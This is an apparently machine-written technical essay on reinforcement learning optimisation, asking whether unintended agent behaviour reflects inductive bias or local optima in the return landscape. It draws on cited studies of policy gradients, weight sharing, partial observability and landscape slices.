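# Inductive bias and optimisation dynamics as explanations of what neural networks learn in reinforcement learning

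## What do the two explanations claim?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program, the *agent*, acts in an environment such as a game, a maze or a simulated robot body. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward in later attempts. When a neural network chooses the actions, training often produces behaviour that nobody intended. For example, a simulated walker may limp, or a maze agent may head for the corner where the goal usually lies even when the goal is elsewhere.

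When a trained network behaves oddly, one common explanation is that training got stuck, meaning that better behaviour exists but no small change to the network leads towards it. The other is that the learning system has an *inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions over others that does not come from the data, and that this preference favours the odd behaviour. The first explanation only makes sense if better behaviour was available. The two are sometimes rivals, but they can overlap, because people use "inductive bias" for anything from the network's architecture to the whole training procedure.

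### How an agent learns from reward

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the agent's observations and outputs a probability for each possible action. The network's adjustable numbers are its parameters, or weights. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks them at each step. If the factor is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the tenth step adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return.

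The agent's choices and the environment both involve chance, so training aims to maximise the expected return, written R(w) for a network with weights w. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines the *regret* of a network as G(w) = R_max − R(w), where R_max is the best expected return that any setting of the weights can reach. Minimising regret is therefore the same as maximising expected return, and zero regret means that no other setting of the weights gives a higher expected return.

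Many training algorithms follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises expected return fastest. The agent plays some episodes, and the algorithm records each action and the return that followed, then shifts the weights to make each action more probable in proportion to that return. The update uses only actions that the agent took, so an agent that rarely goes right provides little evidence about going right. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, call this a coupling between learning and data generation. Ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this coupling, because the network fits a fixed set of correct answers.

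### The landscape and the places where training stalls

The return landscape is a surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the expected return. Turned upside down, it is the regret landscape. A policy gradient method climbs the return landscape using only the local slope. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that, for many common kinds of policy, such methods provably converge to a local optimum, which may not be the highest point on the landscape.

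Here, a *local optimum* is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, although a better setting exists elsewhere. On a plot of regret or loss, it is a local minimum. A *saddle* is a point where the slope is zero but the surface rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. A *plateau* is a region where the gradient is so small that training looks stuck, although an improving direction exists. Schaul and colleagues define a plateau more narrowly, as a point on the learning curve where progress has slowed to some small rate ε and is about to speed up again. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

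Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the action that matches the situation. A network that always succeeds in the second situation and always fails in the first is exactly at a saddle point. When the two success probabilities add up to one, the rate of improvement is 2J²(1−J)², where J is the success probability in the first situation. This rate falls from 0.125 at J = 0.5 to about 0.0002 at J = 0.01, more than six hundred times slower, even though there is always a direction that increases reward.

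The learning curve alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is flat in all of them. Sampling adds a further complication, since an algorithm can only estimate the reward landscape from a limited number of episodes. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) maps this landscape for a simulated humanoid and finds that it looks well-behaved when each point is estimated from many samples, but with few samples it is so noisy that good and bad points are indistinguishable. Learning can therefore stall because the estimates are poor, even where the true landscape has a slope the algorithm could climb.

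Researchers worried about bad local minima long before deep reinforcement learning. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) recount how this worry contributed to scepticism about neural networks in the 1990s and early 2000s, until practice showed that large networks with standard training reach good solutions anyway. Some later work suggested that at sufficient scale all local minima perform about as well as the best one. These results may not hold for agents, because Schaul and colleagues find that the saddles in the two-situation problem disappear once the network learns from correct answers instead of from its own rewarded actions.

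### An agent that always passes on the left

Suppose an agent has to cross a room to a goal straight ahead, with a pillar on the centre line. The left and right routes around the pillar are mirror images, and each takes ten steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 either route has a discounted return of about 0.35. After training, the agent passes on the left every time.

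*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar case in simulated vehicles that had learned to reach their goals quickly without colliding. When two identical vehicles had to swap places, left and right were equally fast, yet both kept to the right. They still did so when their starting positions were slightly offset sideways, and switched only when a larger offset made the other side noticeably shorter. Two vehicles of different size and speed passed on the left instead. The pillar differs from these vehicles in that it does not move. Two moving vehicles gain from agreeing on a side, which gives them a reason to be consistent but not a reason to choose one side over the other.

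There are at least six candidate accounts of the left-passing habit.

The most mundane explanation is that going left really does earn more reward. Perhaps the floor is slightly slippery on the right, or the reward function contains a term that its designer forgot. Chen and colleagues created such a difference on purpose, with a small penalty for having the other vehicle on the undesired side. From the same initial weights, they trained one policy to keep left and another to keep right, and both learned their rule. A modest difference in reward was enough to override any initial bias toward one side. Murphy gives an unintended example, in which a football agent earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than try to win. The fault there is in the reward, since the agent does well by the reward it has.

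A second explanation is that training is stuck at a worse solution. If the pillar is moved a little, the right-hand route takes eight steps and could earn 0.43. The network has mastered the left-hand route but still hits the wall half the time on the right, so going right currently earns about 0.22. A small shift of probability towards the right therefore lowers the return, so the policy gradient pushes the network back to the left.

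Alternatively, the architecture may favour left. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for image input, slide small filters across a picture, and programmers surround the picture with zeros so that the output keeps its size. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that at the standard image size of 224 by 224 pixels, two widely used families of image classifier in effect apply this padding only at the left and top edges of the layers that shrink the image. Some of the learned filters were visibly lopsided. Retraining at 225 by 225 pixels, where the padding is even, removed most of the asymmetry. These networks label images, so the result establishes a mechanism but does not show whether it would ever make an agent turn left.

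The optimiser, meaning the update rule with its step size and batch size, might also favour the habit. Pascanu and colleagues showed that optimisers affect which solution a network learns. They trained the same small network from the same initial weights on a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, using three different optimisers. The network trained with one of them, Shampoo, had internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions, and it forgot less of the earlier tasks. But the optimiser is a weak explanation of *left* in particular, since the formula for plain gradient ascent doesn't distinguish left from right. It could favour "always one side" over "sometimes either", but something else would have to determine which side.

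A network's habits could come from chance events early in training. A random number, the *seed*, determines the initial weights and the sampling in a training run. If the agent happens to go left in its first few successful episodes, the update makes going left more probable, so the next batch contains more episodes in which it goes left, and over further updates this becomes a fixed habit. Chen and colleagues attribute the conventions of their original vehicles largely to the initial weights and the randomly generated training cases. If they are right, different seeds should produce vehicles with different conventions.

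Finally, the training data may have been unbalanced. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where the goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and anywhere in the grid, with equal probability, in the rest. For part of training, the agent headed for the top-left region wherever the goal was, passing through the goal on the way if it could. It learned to go straight to the goal only later. If someone had stopped the run early, the agent's tendency to head for that corner would have looked baffling, even though it was caused by where the goals had been placed.

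### Does the habit cost anything?

The six accounts divide into two groups once the habit's return is known. With the pillar off centre, always passing left earns 0.35 out of a possible 0.43, a regret of about 0.08. A local optimum could explain this gap, but so could a plateau, noisy estimates or too little training. The corner-seeking agent of Elliott and colleagues also earned less than it could have, but it moved past that behaviour with further training. This suggests slow progress more than a local optimum, although noise in the updates can also move a network out of a shallow optimum.

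When the pillar is on the centre line, always passing left, always passing right and tossing a coin at the pillar all have zero regret. Getting stuck at a worse solution therefore cannot explain why an agent always passes left, whatever its learning curve looked like. The candidate explanations for why training produced this policy rather than an equally good one are the architecture, the optimiser, early chance and the data. The difference between these policies can still matter a great deal after training. In a room with the left side blocked, an agent that only ever learned to pass left may fail where one that learned to toss a coin copes.

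Deciding which case applies is hard because the return must be calculated from the rewards used in training. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many agents do not directly optimise the score that people later judge them by. One common practice is to clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that the same settings can be used across different games. Suppose the left-hand route passes two coins worth 2 points each and the right-hand route passes one coin worth 10. The right-hand route earns more in the game, 10 points to 4, but after clipping the left-hand route earns more, 2 to 1. An agent that always goes left therefore looks stuck when judged by the game's score, even though it has found the best solution to the problem it was trained on.

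A limit of the network can go unnoticed in the same way. R_max in the definition of regret is the best that *this network* can do with any weights, so if the architecture cannot represent a better policy, regret can be zero even though that policy exists. Elliott and colleagues assume that the network can express an optimal policy. In practice this needs checking, because a larger network would fix a limit of the architecture but might not help with a local optimum.

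### Two meanings of inductive bias

*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018), following a 1980 paper by Tom Mitchell, defines an inductive bias as something that lets a learning algorithm prioritise one solution over another independently of the observed data. Some such preference is unavoidable, since many solutions can fit the same data equally well. The definition does not restrict where the preference comes from, and researchers differ on which sources they count as inductive bias.

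In the narrow use, inductive bias means architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so it favours rules that hold at every position in an image. A fully connected layer, in which every input can affect every output, has only a weak preference of this kind. In reinforcement learning, *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares networks that estimate how good each position in a maze is for reaching a given goal. A standard network generalised wrongly across the maze, but one with a more structured design did not. The paper concludes from ablation experiments on the architecture that this difference came mainly from the design and not from the learning objective, a distinction that requires a definition of "inductive bias" that excludes the objective.

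In its wide use, "inductive bias" covers everything that tilts learning towards some solutions. Battaglia and colleagues list optimisation algorithms, weight decay and training curricula among the non-relational biases of deep learning. Pascanu and colleagues argue that the optimiser deserves as much attention as the architecture because it also tilts learning. The term is even broader in reinforcement learning, where Hessel and colleagues apply it to reward clipping, the discount factor, repeating each chosen action a fixed number of times, preprocessing the screen image, and using settings that earlier researchers had tuned.

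They also measured the effects of some of these choices. In a chain of nine states with a large reward at the right-hand end, their agent learned well with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.9 and worse with lower or higher ones. They then replaced several hand-made choices with components that adapt during training. The adaptive agent stayed competitive on 57 Atari games, and on 28 control tasks, without any retuning, it did much better than an agent with the Atari settings. A good part of what had seemed like general learning ability was therefore the result of tuning for Atari.

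In this wide sense of inductive bias, the two explanations of the left-passing agent are no longer alternatives. Which local optimum a network reaches depends on its starting weights and the optimiser's updates. Both are part of the learning procedure, so reaching the worse optimum is itself an effect of inductive bias. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) makes nearly the same point when it describes loss functions as biasing the search in ways that can lead to locally optimal solutions. Pascanu and colleagues give an example that fits either explanation. Gradient descent tends to end at a minimum close to its starting point, which can be described as the network getting stuck if the minimum is bad, or as a helpful bias towards solutions with small weights if it is good. Even the explanation that passing left really earns more reward becomes one about inductive bias if the extra reward comes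 from clipping or discounting.

Inductive bias in the broad sense covers nearly every candidate explanation, so choosing between them requires narrower terms. *Architectural bias* is the preference that comes from the network's structure and the distribution of its initial weights. *Optimiser bias* comes from the update rule, step size and batch size. *Training dynamics* are the path that the weights take, including the effect of the agent's behaviour on its later data. "Local optimum" describes the shape of the objective's surface at the point where training ended. This description can be true together with any of the other explanations, because the architecture helps to determine where the local optima are, while the optimiser and chance early in training determine which one the agent reaches.

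## Can a policy be stuck at a local optimum?

Whether a return landscape has local optima depends on how the weights control the action probabilities. If every action in every situation has its own weight, there are provably no bad local optima, as long as training keeps visiting every situation. If actions or situations share weights, as they do in any practical network, bad local optima can exist, and some examples are small enough to check by hand. Training can also stall for a very long time where there is no local optimum.

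### One choice among several actions

In the simplest case, an agent makes a single choice and receives reward r_i for action i. Most policy networks end in a *softmax*, which turns one number per action, the *logit* θ_i, into a probability:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

Raising one logit makes its action more probable and all the others less probable. The expected reward is R = Σ_j p_j r_j. The derivative of p_j with respect to θ_i is p_i(1 − p_i) when j = i, and −p_i p_j otherwise, so

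∂R/∂θ_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − R).

Under gradient ascent, each action's logit therefore changes in proportion to how often the agent takes that action and how much better than average it is. The best action is better than average unless the agent already takes it every time, so its logit always rises, and training has no local optimum to get stuck at.

The factor p_i still causes problems. Take three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The average reward is 0.892, and the three logits change at rates 0.00108, 0.00784 and −0.00892. The second-best action's logit grows about seven times faster than the best one's because the agent takes that action 98 times as often. Probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so the best action becomes less probable at first. Expected reward increases because the agent takes the zero-reward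 action less often.

The second-best logit later starts to fall, once the best action is more than nine times as probable as the worthless one and the average reward therefore exceeds 0.9. With only the top two actions left and a step size of 1, the best action's probability takes about 540 steps to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 5,100 steps if it starts from 0.001. Anyone who stopped the run before then would probably conclude that it had converged on the wrong action.

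With more actions, a policy can stay far from the optimum for longer. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) considers a policy that starts with equal probabilities on K actions, only one of which earns a reward. With step sizes of at most 1, each step of exact gradient ascent lowers 1/p by at most 4.5, where p is the probability of the rewarded action. Since 1/p starts at K, reaching p = 0.1 takes at least (K − 10)/4.5 steps, which is about 220 for a thousand actions and 220,000 for a million. Until then, the expected reward is at least 0.9 below the optimum.

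The update rule is partly responsible. Bhandari and Russo (2019) point out in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* that a nearly deterministic softmax policy hardly responds to changes in its weights, and that successful methods have to correct for this. One correction, the *natural policy gradient*, in effect removes the factor p_i here. The three rates then become 0.108, 0.008 and −0.892, so the best action gains more than thirteen times faster than the second-best, on the same landscape and from the same starting point.

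### A separate entry for every situation

Most agents make many choices in a row. The return is then no longer an average of fixed rewards, because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. A *tabular* policy is a table with one row of logits for each situation, or *state*.

Even so, any point where a tabular policy's gradient is zero is a global optimum. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) describes results by Agarwal and colleagues, Bhandari and Russo, and Mei and colleagues that establish this through a property called *gradient domination*. Under this property, some measure of the gradient's size puts an upper limit on the policy's regret, so the regret must be zero when the gradient is zero. Adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, known as *entropy regularisation*, gives a stronger version of the property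 that also guarantees fast convergence, but to the policy that is best for the modified reward.

These guarantees assume exact gradients, a complete table, and training that reaches every state. The room with the off-centre pillar shows why the last condition matters. There the left-hand route earned 0.35 and the right-hand route up to 0.43. Suppose the right-hand route needs two right turns, one at the pillar and one at a corner behind it, and that an agent that misses the second turn hits the wall and earns nothing. If p is the probability of the first turn and q the probability of the second, the expected return is

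R = 0.35(1 − p) + 0.43pq.

When p is zero, the agent never sees the corner, so q makes no difference. If q is also below about 0.81, a small increase in p lowers the return, so no small change to the policy improves it, even though p = q = 1 would give a higher return. This local optimum disappears if some training episodes start at the corner, because q then affects the return whatever p is, and training raises q until turning right at the pillar increases the return.

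A softmax with finite logits never makes p exactly zero, so with exact gradients q keeps improving. But it improves at a rate proportional to p, which is shrinking. A guarantee about where training eventually ends up is of little use if getting there takes too long. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) ran exact gradient ascent on a tabular policy in a five-by-five grid. About a quarter of the random starting points led to the smaller of two rewards, where the landscape was very flat.

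### What sampling changes

Real training algorithms estimate the gradient from actions the agent happened to take. In the three-action example, the simplest estimate uses one trial with reward r to raise the logit of the chosen action by r(1 − p_i) and lower every other logit by r·p_i, where p_i is the current probability of the action whose logit is being changed.

In 98% of trials, the agent takes the second-best action, and the best action's logit falls by 0.009. In 1% of trials it takes the best action, whose logit then rises by 0.99. The remaining trials earn no reward and leave the logit unchanged. The average change per trial is 0.00108, the rate calculated above, but it comes from frequent small decreases and rare large increases. A batch of 100 trials has a 37% chance of not including the best action, and in such a batch every rewarded trial lowers that action's logit.

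Practitioners reduce this problem by subtracting a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the average reward, from each reward. With a baseline of 0.892, taking the second-best action lowers the best action's logit by only 0.00008, while taking the best action raises it by about 0.11. The average update is still 0.00108, but the updates are much less noisy.

A baseline cannot help if the agent never encounters the reward. Suppose the only reward lies at the end of a corridor that requires twenty correct left-or-right choices, and any mistake ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. The exact gradient points towards the reward from the start, but the sampled gradient is zero until the first success. Bhandari and Russo treat this problem as separate from the shape of the optimisation landscape, and note that a stochastic policy's random exploration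 may not be enough to reach an optimal policy.

### When actions share weights

A network with fewer weights than table entries cannot adjust each probability independently, which can create local optima even for a single choice with known rewards. *Surrogate Objectives for Batch Policy Optimization in One-step Decision Making* (Chen, Gummadi and colleagues, 2019) proved that the number of local maxima for a linear model followed by a softmax can grow exponentially with the number of actions and features.

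Their building block has five actions with rewards 1, 2, −1, 2 and 1. One weight w controls all five logits, which are 2w, w, 0, −w and −2w. Increasing w raises the logit of the second action, which earns 2, but it raises the logit of the first action, which earns only 1, twice as much. At w = 0 the five actions are equally likely and the expected reward is 1. As w becomes very large in either direction, the agent almost always takes one of the outer actions, and the expected reward approaches 1 again. The expected reward peaks at about 1.106 when w ≈ 1.38 and when w ≈ −1.38. The slope is zero only at these two peaks and at the dip at w = 0.

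The proof then places t copies of this block side by side, for a total of 5t actions and t weights. Each weight still has one peak on either side of zero, whatever the values of the other weights, so the landscape has 2^t peaks. With ten copies, there are 50 actions, ten weights and 1,024 peaks.

But all of these peaks are equally high, so a network that reaches any of them has zero regret. Chen, Gummadi and colleagues suggest, without proof, that a small perturbation could make one peak the highest while keeping the others. The peaks would remain because each one curves downwards in all directions, so a small enough change in the rewards shifts it only slightly. In the five-action block, raising the second action's reward from 2 to 2.1 makes the right-hand peak about 1.125 and the left-hand peak about 1.107. A network that starts on the left climbs to the lower peak and stays there, even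 with exact gradients.

In the same example, the architecture limits reward much more than the local optimum does. A tabular policy could get arbitrarily close to a reward of 2, while the single-weight model cannot get past about 1.1 at either peak. Even at the worse peak, the model's regret relative to its own best weights is nearly zero, so giving each action its own logit would help far more than finding the better peak.

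The theorem describes a worst case, and the problem appears less severe in the same paper's experiments. The researchers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by treating each label as an action with a known reward. Maximising expected reward directly gave a test error of 19.9%, compared with 10.4% for the usual supervised objective. With much longer training, both methods reached about 6.5%, so most of the original gap was due to slow progress rather than the policy being permanently stuck.

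Changing the objective can remove the local optima without changing the policy class. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* and *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) both extend the exponential result to learning from recorded decisions. The earlier paper also proves that, for the same linear softmax policies, a reward-weighted sum of the *logarithms* of the probabilities is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. But even with unlimited data, the best policy for this objective spreads its probability over several actions instead of always choosing the best one. The concavity guarantee also does not hold for deep networks.

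### Wide networks and connected sets of good policies

Sharing weights causes fewer problems when a network has many of them. Zeng and colleagues study the set of all policies whose return is at least some level λ, called a *superlevel set*. The set is *connected* if a continuous path within it joins any two of its policies. On a landscape with two separate peaks, the set splits into two parts when λ is above the pass between them. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for tabular policies, the set is connected at every level.

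The proof builds the path by mixing two policies, giving more weight in each state to the policy that visits it more often. The pillar room shows why this weighting is needed. Suppose one policy always goes left and would miss the turn at the corner (p = 0, q = 0), while another always makes both right turns (p = 1, q = 1). Averaging their probabilities gives p = q = 0.5 and a return of about 0.28, which is worse than either policy's return. But the first policy never visits the corner, so the weighted mixture uses only the second policy's behaviour there. This gives p = 0.5 and q = 1, with a return of 0.39, halfway between the two policies' returns. In general, the frequency with which the mixture visits each state and takes each action is a weighted average of the two policies' frequencies. Its return is therefore the same weighted average of their returns and cannot fall below the lower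 one.

Zeng and colleagues extend the result to neural networks under several conditions:

- Every policy must keep returning to every state.
- Each state must give the network a different input.
- The first layer must have at least twice as many units as there are states, and later layers must get steadily narrower.
- The units must use an activation function that is strictly increasing and covers all real numbers, such as the leaky ReLU, which rules out the ordinary ReLU.

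An agent in a ten-by-ten grid with a fixed goal has 100 states and needs 200 units in the first layer. If the goal can be in any cell, there are up to 10,000 combinations of agent and goal positions, so the first layer needs up to 20,000 units. For an agent that sees camera images, the layer would have to be far too large, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is impractical for large numbers of states.

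Because the policies that earn a return of at least λ form a connected set for every λ, no isolated peak can exist below the global optimum. Such a peak, with return λ, would be disconnected from the better policies in that set. A path therefore connects any policy to a global optimum without the return ever falling below its starting value.

However, the route may be flat for a long way, and the gradient is zero on flat ground. In the tabular pillar room, an agent with p = 0 and q = 0.5 can raise q to 1 without lowering its return and then raise p, but the gradient does not push q up. The starting policy is still a local optimum by definition, because no small change improves the return. Connectedness does not exclude saddles or local minima either. Zeng and colleagues describe a volcano-shaped surface whose superlevel sets are all discs or rings, and therefore connected, although the slope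 is zero at the bottom of the crater. They also construct a surface where the only points with zero slope are two separate, equally high peaks, which shows that gradient domination does not imply connectedness.

### Situations that look the same

Both the tabular results and the wide-network result assume the agent can tell all states apart. Under *partial observability*, different states can produce the same observation, and a policy without memory must behave identically in those states.

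Suppose the agent's camera shows the same picture at the pillar and at the corner behind it. The two turns now share one probability θ, and the expected return becomes

R = 0.35(1 − θ) + 0.43θ².

Always going left (θ = 0) still earns 0.35, and always turning right (θ = 1) still earns 0.43. But as θ increases from 0 to 1, the return falls to a minimum of about 0.28 near θ = 0.41 before it rises. An agent that starts below 0.41 ends up always going left, even if it follows the exact gradient forever. The policies that earn at least 0.35 form two separate sets, θ = 0 and everything above about 0.81. The tabular agent's flat path out no longer exists, because the agent can't change what it does at the second turn without also changing what it does at the first.

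This is a true local optimum, and it arises because the agent can't observe whether it has already turned. Giving the agent a memory of this would restore two separate probabilities. Partial observation causes the same problem in a classic control task, steering a linear system at minimum quadratic cost. Zeng and colleagues cite work by Fatkhullin and Polyak showing that the good controllers form a connected set when the controller sees the full state, but not when it sees only part of the state.

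No known method can efficiently avoid such traps in every case. Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign*, cite results going back to the 1990s that finding the best policy with bounded memory is NP-hard. They also note that such worst-case results are weak evidence about typical problems, and they analyse a specific task whose landscape is much better than the worst case.

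### A multiplication task with verifiable rewards

The task is a small-scale version of training language models to reason with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks only the final answer. The agent reads a sequence of T symbols and must multiply them in order using a fixed multiplication table. It writes one token after each symbol and earns a reward of 1 if the last token is the correct product. The intermediate tokens earn no reward, so the agent has to learn its own way of keeping track of the running product.

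The simplest version is parity, where the symbols are 0 and 1 and the answer is whether the number of ones is odd. In the basic model, the policy is a table that chooses each token based on the current symbol, the previous token and the position in the sequence. The agent cannot see earlier symbols, so if it writes the same token for two different running products, it cannot tell them apart at any later step.

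Rubin and Ringel treat each deterministic table as a configuration of a *spin glass*, a physical model of many interacting magnets whose energy can have many local minima. Each table entry corresponds to one magnet, and the energy is minus the expected reward. It is enough to study deterministic tables because each entry is used at most once per episode, which makes the expected reward linear in that entry's probabilities. If a policy at a local maximum mixes two actions in some entry, both must be equally good, so either can take all the probability without changing the expected reward. Every local maximum is therefore connected to a deterministic table by a path along which the expected reward is constant.

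They then prove that from any of these tables, a sequence of changes to single entries leads to a perfect table without ever lowering the reward. The main step deals with the case where two running products share a token. There are exactly as many tokens as possible products, so some other token must be unused, and the table can start using it without lowering the reward.

The path to a better policy may be flat, as in the pillar room. Parity with eight symbols has about a billion deterministic tables. Rubin and Ringel found that only 128 of them are always right and that more than 98% score exactly one half, no better than guessing. If a table loses the running product at two separate steps, changing any single entry leaves its score at one half, so the gradient there is zero.

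This matches what happened in training. A random search that changed one entry at a time and accepted changes of equal reward solved all the tasks of this type. Exact local updates of the policy's probabilities often failed because they don't move between policies with equal reward. Periodically resetting 2% of the entries to random values helped, and a strong entropy bonus helped on about half of the tasks.

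Rubin and Ringel found true local maxima when they changed the assumptions. When the table had to use the same entries at every position, which is a form of weight sharing, most starting points led to local maxima, but these were shallow and involved only a few input sequences. When neighbouring symbols were correlated, which changes only the training data, only about 12% of starting points led to local maxima, but escaping them meant failing on a sizeable fraction of inputs.

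They also tested whether the result carries over to a small transformer, the architecture behind language models. They trained it to imitate successive tables along an escape path and measured the reward on the straight line between each pair of successive weight settings. The reward did not drop in 159 of the 180 steps, and in the rest it dropped by at most 0.002. So the network can follow such a path, although here its training targets specified each next step.

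Without a teacher, transformers trained from scratch on gradually longer sequences never got beyond length two when the entropy bonus was 0.1 or less. With a bonus of 0.3, five of eight runs on one task and three of eight on another exceeded 95% accuracy at length eight. That bonus is ten to a hundred times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect it would damage a pretrained model. Their proof covers only the narrowest table with uniformly random inputs. The evidence for tables that use more of the sequence comes from the random search.

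## When training stalls, is the landscape or the agent's history to blame?

The landscapes discussed so far are small enough that one can calculate whether a policy is at a local optimum. For a practical network, researchers can only measure the return at selected settings of the weights. Several groups have used such measurements to look for obstacles around trained policies. Others have looked for the cause of stalled training in the agent's history, because earlier training affects both the data the agent collects and how well its network can learn from it.

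### How to draw a slice of a landscape

The simplest slice is a straight line between two trained policies with weights θ₀ and θ₁. Researchers measure the return at (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ as α goes from 0 to 1. A slice can also start at one policy and follow the gradient, which shows what larger and larger training steps would do. For a general view of the area around a policy, researchers pick two random directions and measure the return on a grid in the plane they span.

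Probing the landscape in random directions can mislead, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. A unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 multiplies positive inputs by 6, and so does a unit with weights of 20 and 0.3. But adding 0.1 to both weights raises the factor to about 6.5 for the first unit and 8.0 for the second, so the landscape looks steeper around a network with the second unit, even though the policy is the same.

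*Filter normalisation*, a technique from research on image classifiers, corrects for this. It rescales the part of the random direction that belongs to each filter or unit, so that d becomes

d · ‖θ‖ / ‖d‖,

where θ stands for the weights of that filter and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector. Large weights then change by large amounts and small weights by small amounts. If both weights in the example grow by 5%, the factor rises to about 6.6 in either network.

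Ahmed and colleagues sampled many random directions instead of two. For each direction d, they measured how much the return changed when the parameters moved from θ to θ + αd and from θ to θ − αd. If the surface is roughly quadratic along d, the first change minus the second is 2α times the slope, and their sum is α² times the curvature. Changes of +3 and −3 indicate a slope with no curvature, while −2 and −2 indicate that θ is at a peak along that line.

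### A valley with a way around it

Ahmed and colleagues compared two policies in their five-by-five grid, one that had ended at the smaller reward and one that reached the larger. Along the straight line between them, the return fell far below that of either policy. None of the directions sampled around the worse policy increased the return. By both measurements, the worse policy looks like a local optimum.

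The policy is not at a local optimum. It is tabular, so Zeng and colleagues' method of mixing policies gives a path to the better policy along which the return rises from the first step. The straight line misses this path because the path curves in logit space. The random directions also missed it, even though the table has only 100 entries, because the slope is tiny where a policy is almost deterministic.

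No run ended at the smaller reward when training included an entropy bonus that shrank over time. With the bonus, many of the sampled directions around the worse policy led uphill. When the researchers also made the policies more random, the straight line between them no longer crossed a valley.

### Why a two-dimensional slice is not enough

A local optimum is a claim about every direction, and a network with a million weights has a million independent ones. Suppose the return near a trained policy is

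R(x) = R₀ + g·x − ‖x‖²/2,

where x is the change in the weights and the gradient g has length 1. The best point lies at a distance of 1 along the gradient. A random direction in a million dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and its component along it is typically about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. At a distance of 0.1, the slope therefore changes the return by about 0.0001 up or down, while the curvature lowers it by 0.005. The plot shows a peak centred on the trained policy, but a step of 0.1 along the gradient would raise the return by 0.095.

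Using the gradient as one axis of the plot avoids this error, except at a saddle, where the gradient is zero and perhaps only one direction in a million leads upwards.

A valley between two policies is weak evidence too. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged. Halfway along the straight line between the original and swapped networks, the two units have the same averaged weights, so any computation that relied on their differences is lost. The line can therefore cross a valley even though both ends are the same policy.

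Slices can't rule out local optima either. If the return rises in some direction from the centre of a plot, the policy there is not at a local optimum, provided the plot is fine enough to show any narrow dip and accurate enough that the rise isn't noise. But training that follows this slope may still end at a local optimum outside the plotted plane.

### Some landscapes become smoother with random actions

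Ahmed and colleagues found a better candidate for a local optimum in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their policies drew each action from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ that the researchers set. At one poor policy, with σ = 0, the return curved downwards in 84% of the sampled directions and was nearly flat in the rest. With σ = 1, nearly all of the measured curvature was indistinguishable from sampling noise, and the return rose steadily along a straight line from this policy to a good one.

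In Hopper and in Walker, a two-legged robot, the policies trained with more noise ended with 2 to 8 times the average reward of those trained with σ = 0.1. In HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, all noise levels led to similar final rewards, and the researchers found no pair of policies that noise connected. The results differ even though the three robots have similar mechanics, so a result for one robot is weak evidence about the landscape of another. The steady rise in Hopper is in the noisy objective, so it doesn't show that an agent without noise could have followed the same line.

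The landscape also depends on what the optimiser adjusts. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares optimising a separate torque for each moment of a movement with optimising the weights of a policy network, using the same simulated bodies. When torques were optimised, slices of the landscape around the solutions had many peaks, and longer movements had more of them. When network weights were optimised, the peaks were almost round. A task with a rugged landscape for torques may therefore have a much smoother one for a policy network, at least in the plotted slices.

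### Cliffs along the gradient

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted slices of the reward surface for 27 standard environments, from pole balancing to Atari games. They trained the policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that limits how far one update can change the action probabilities. In easy tasks, a broad peak often filled the whole plot. In games with rare rewards, much of the surface was flat or very noisy. The researchers repeated the plots with 18 seeds in four of the environments, and each environment's surface looked much the same across seeds.

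Some plots for games with rare rewards show that training missed better policies close to the one it found. But these plots are also the least reliable. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error of a plotted point averaged 65% of its height.

Sullivan and colleagues then plotted the return along the gradient, which they estimated from a million steps of play. In almost every environment, they occasionally found *cliffs*, places where the return holds steady or rises briefly and then drops sharply. In a later test, they counted a drop as a cliff only if the return fell by at least half within the first tenth of the plotted distance. Simulators can create such drops by ending an episode as soon as the robot falls over. This rule adds discontinuities to the landscape, according to *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022). A tiny change in the weights may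 determine whether a robot completes a 1,000-step episode or falls at step 100 and loses most of its reward.

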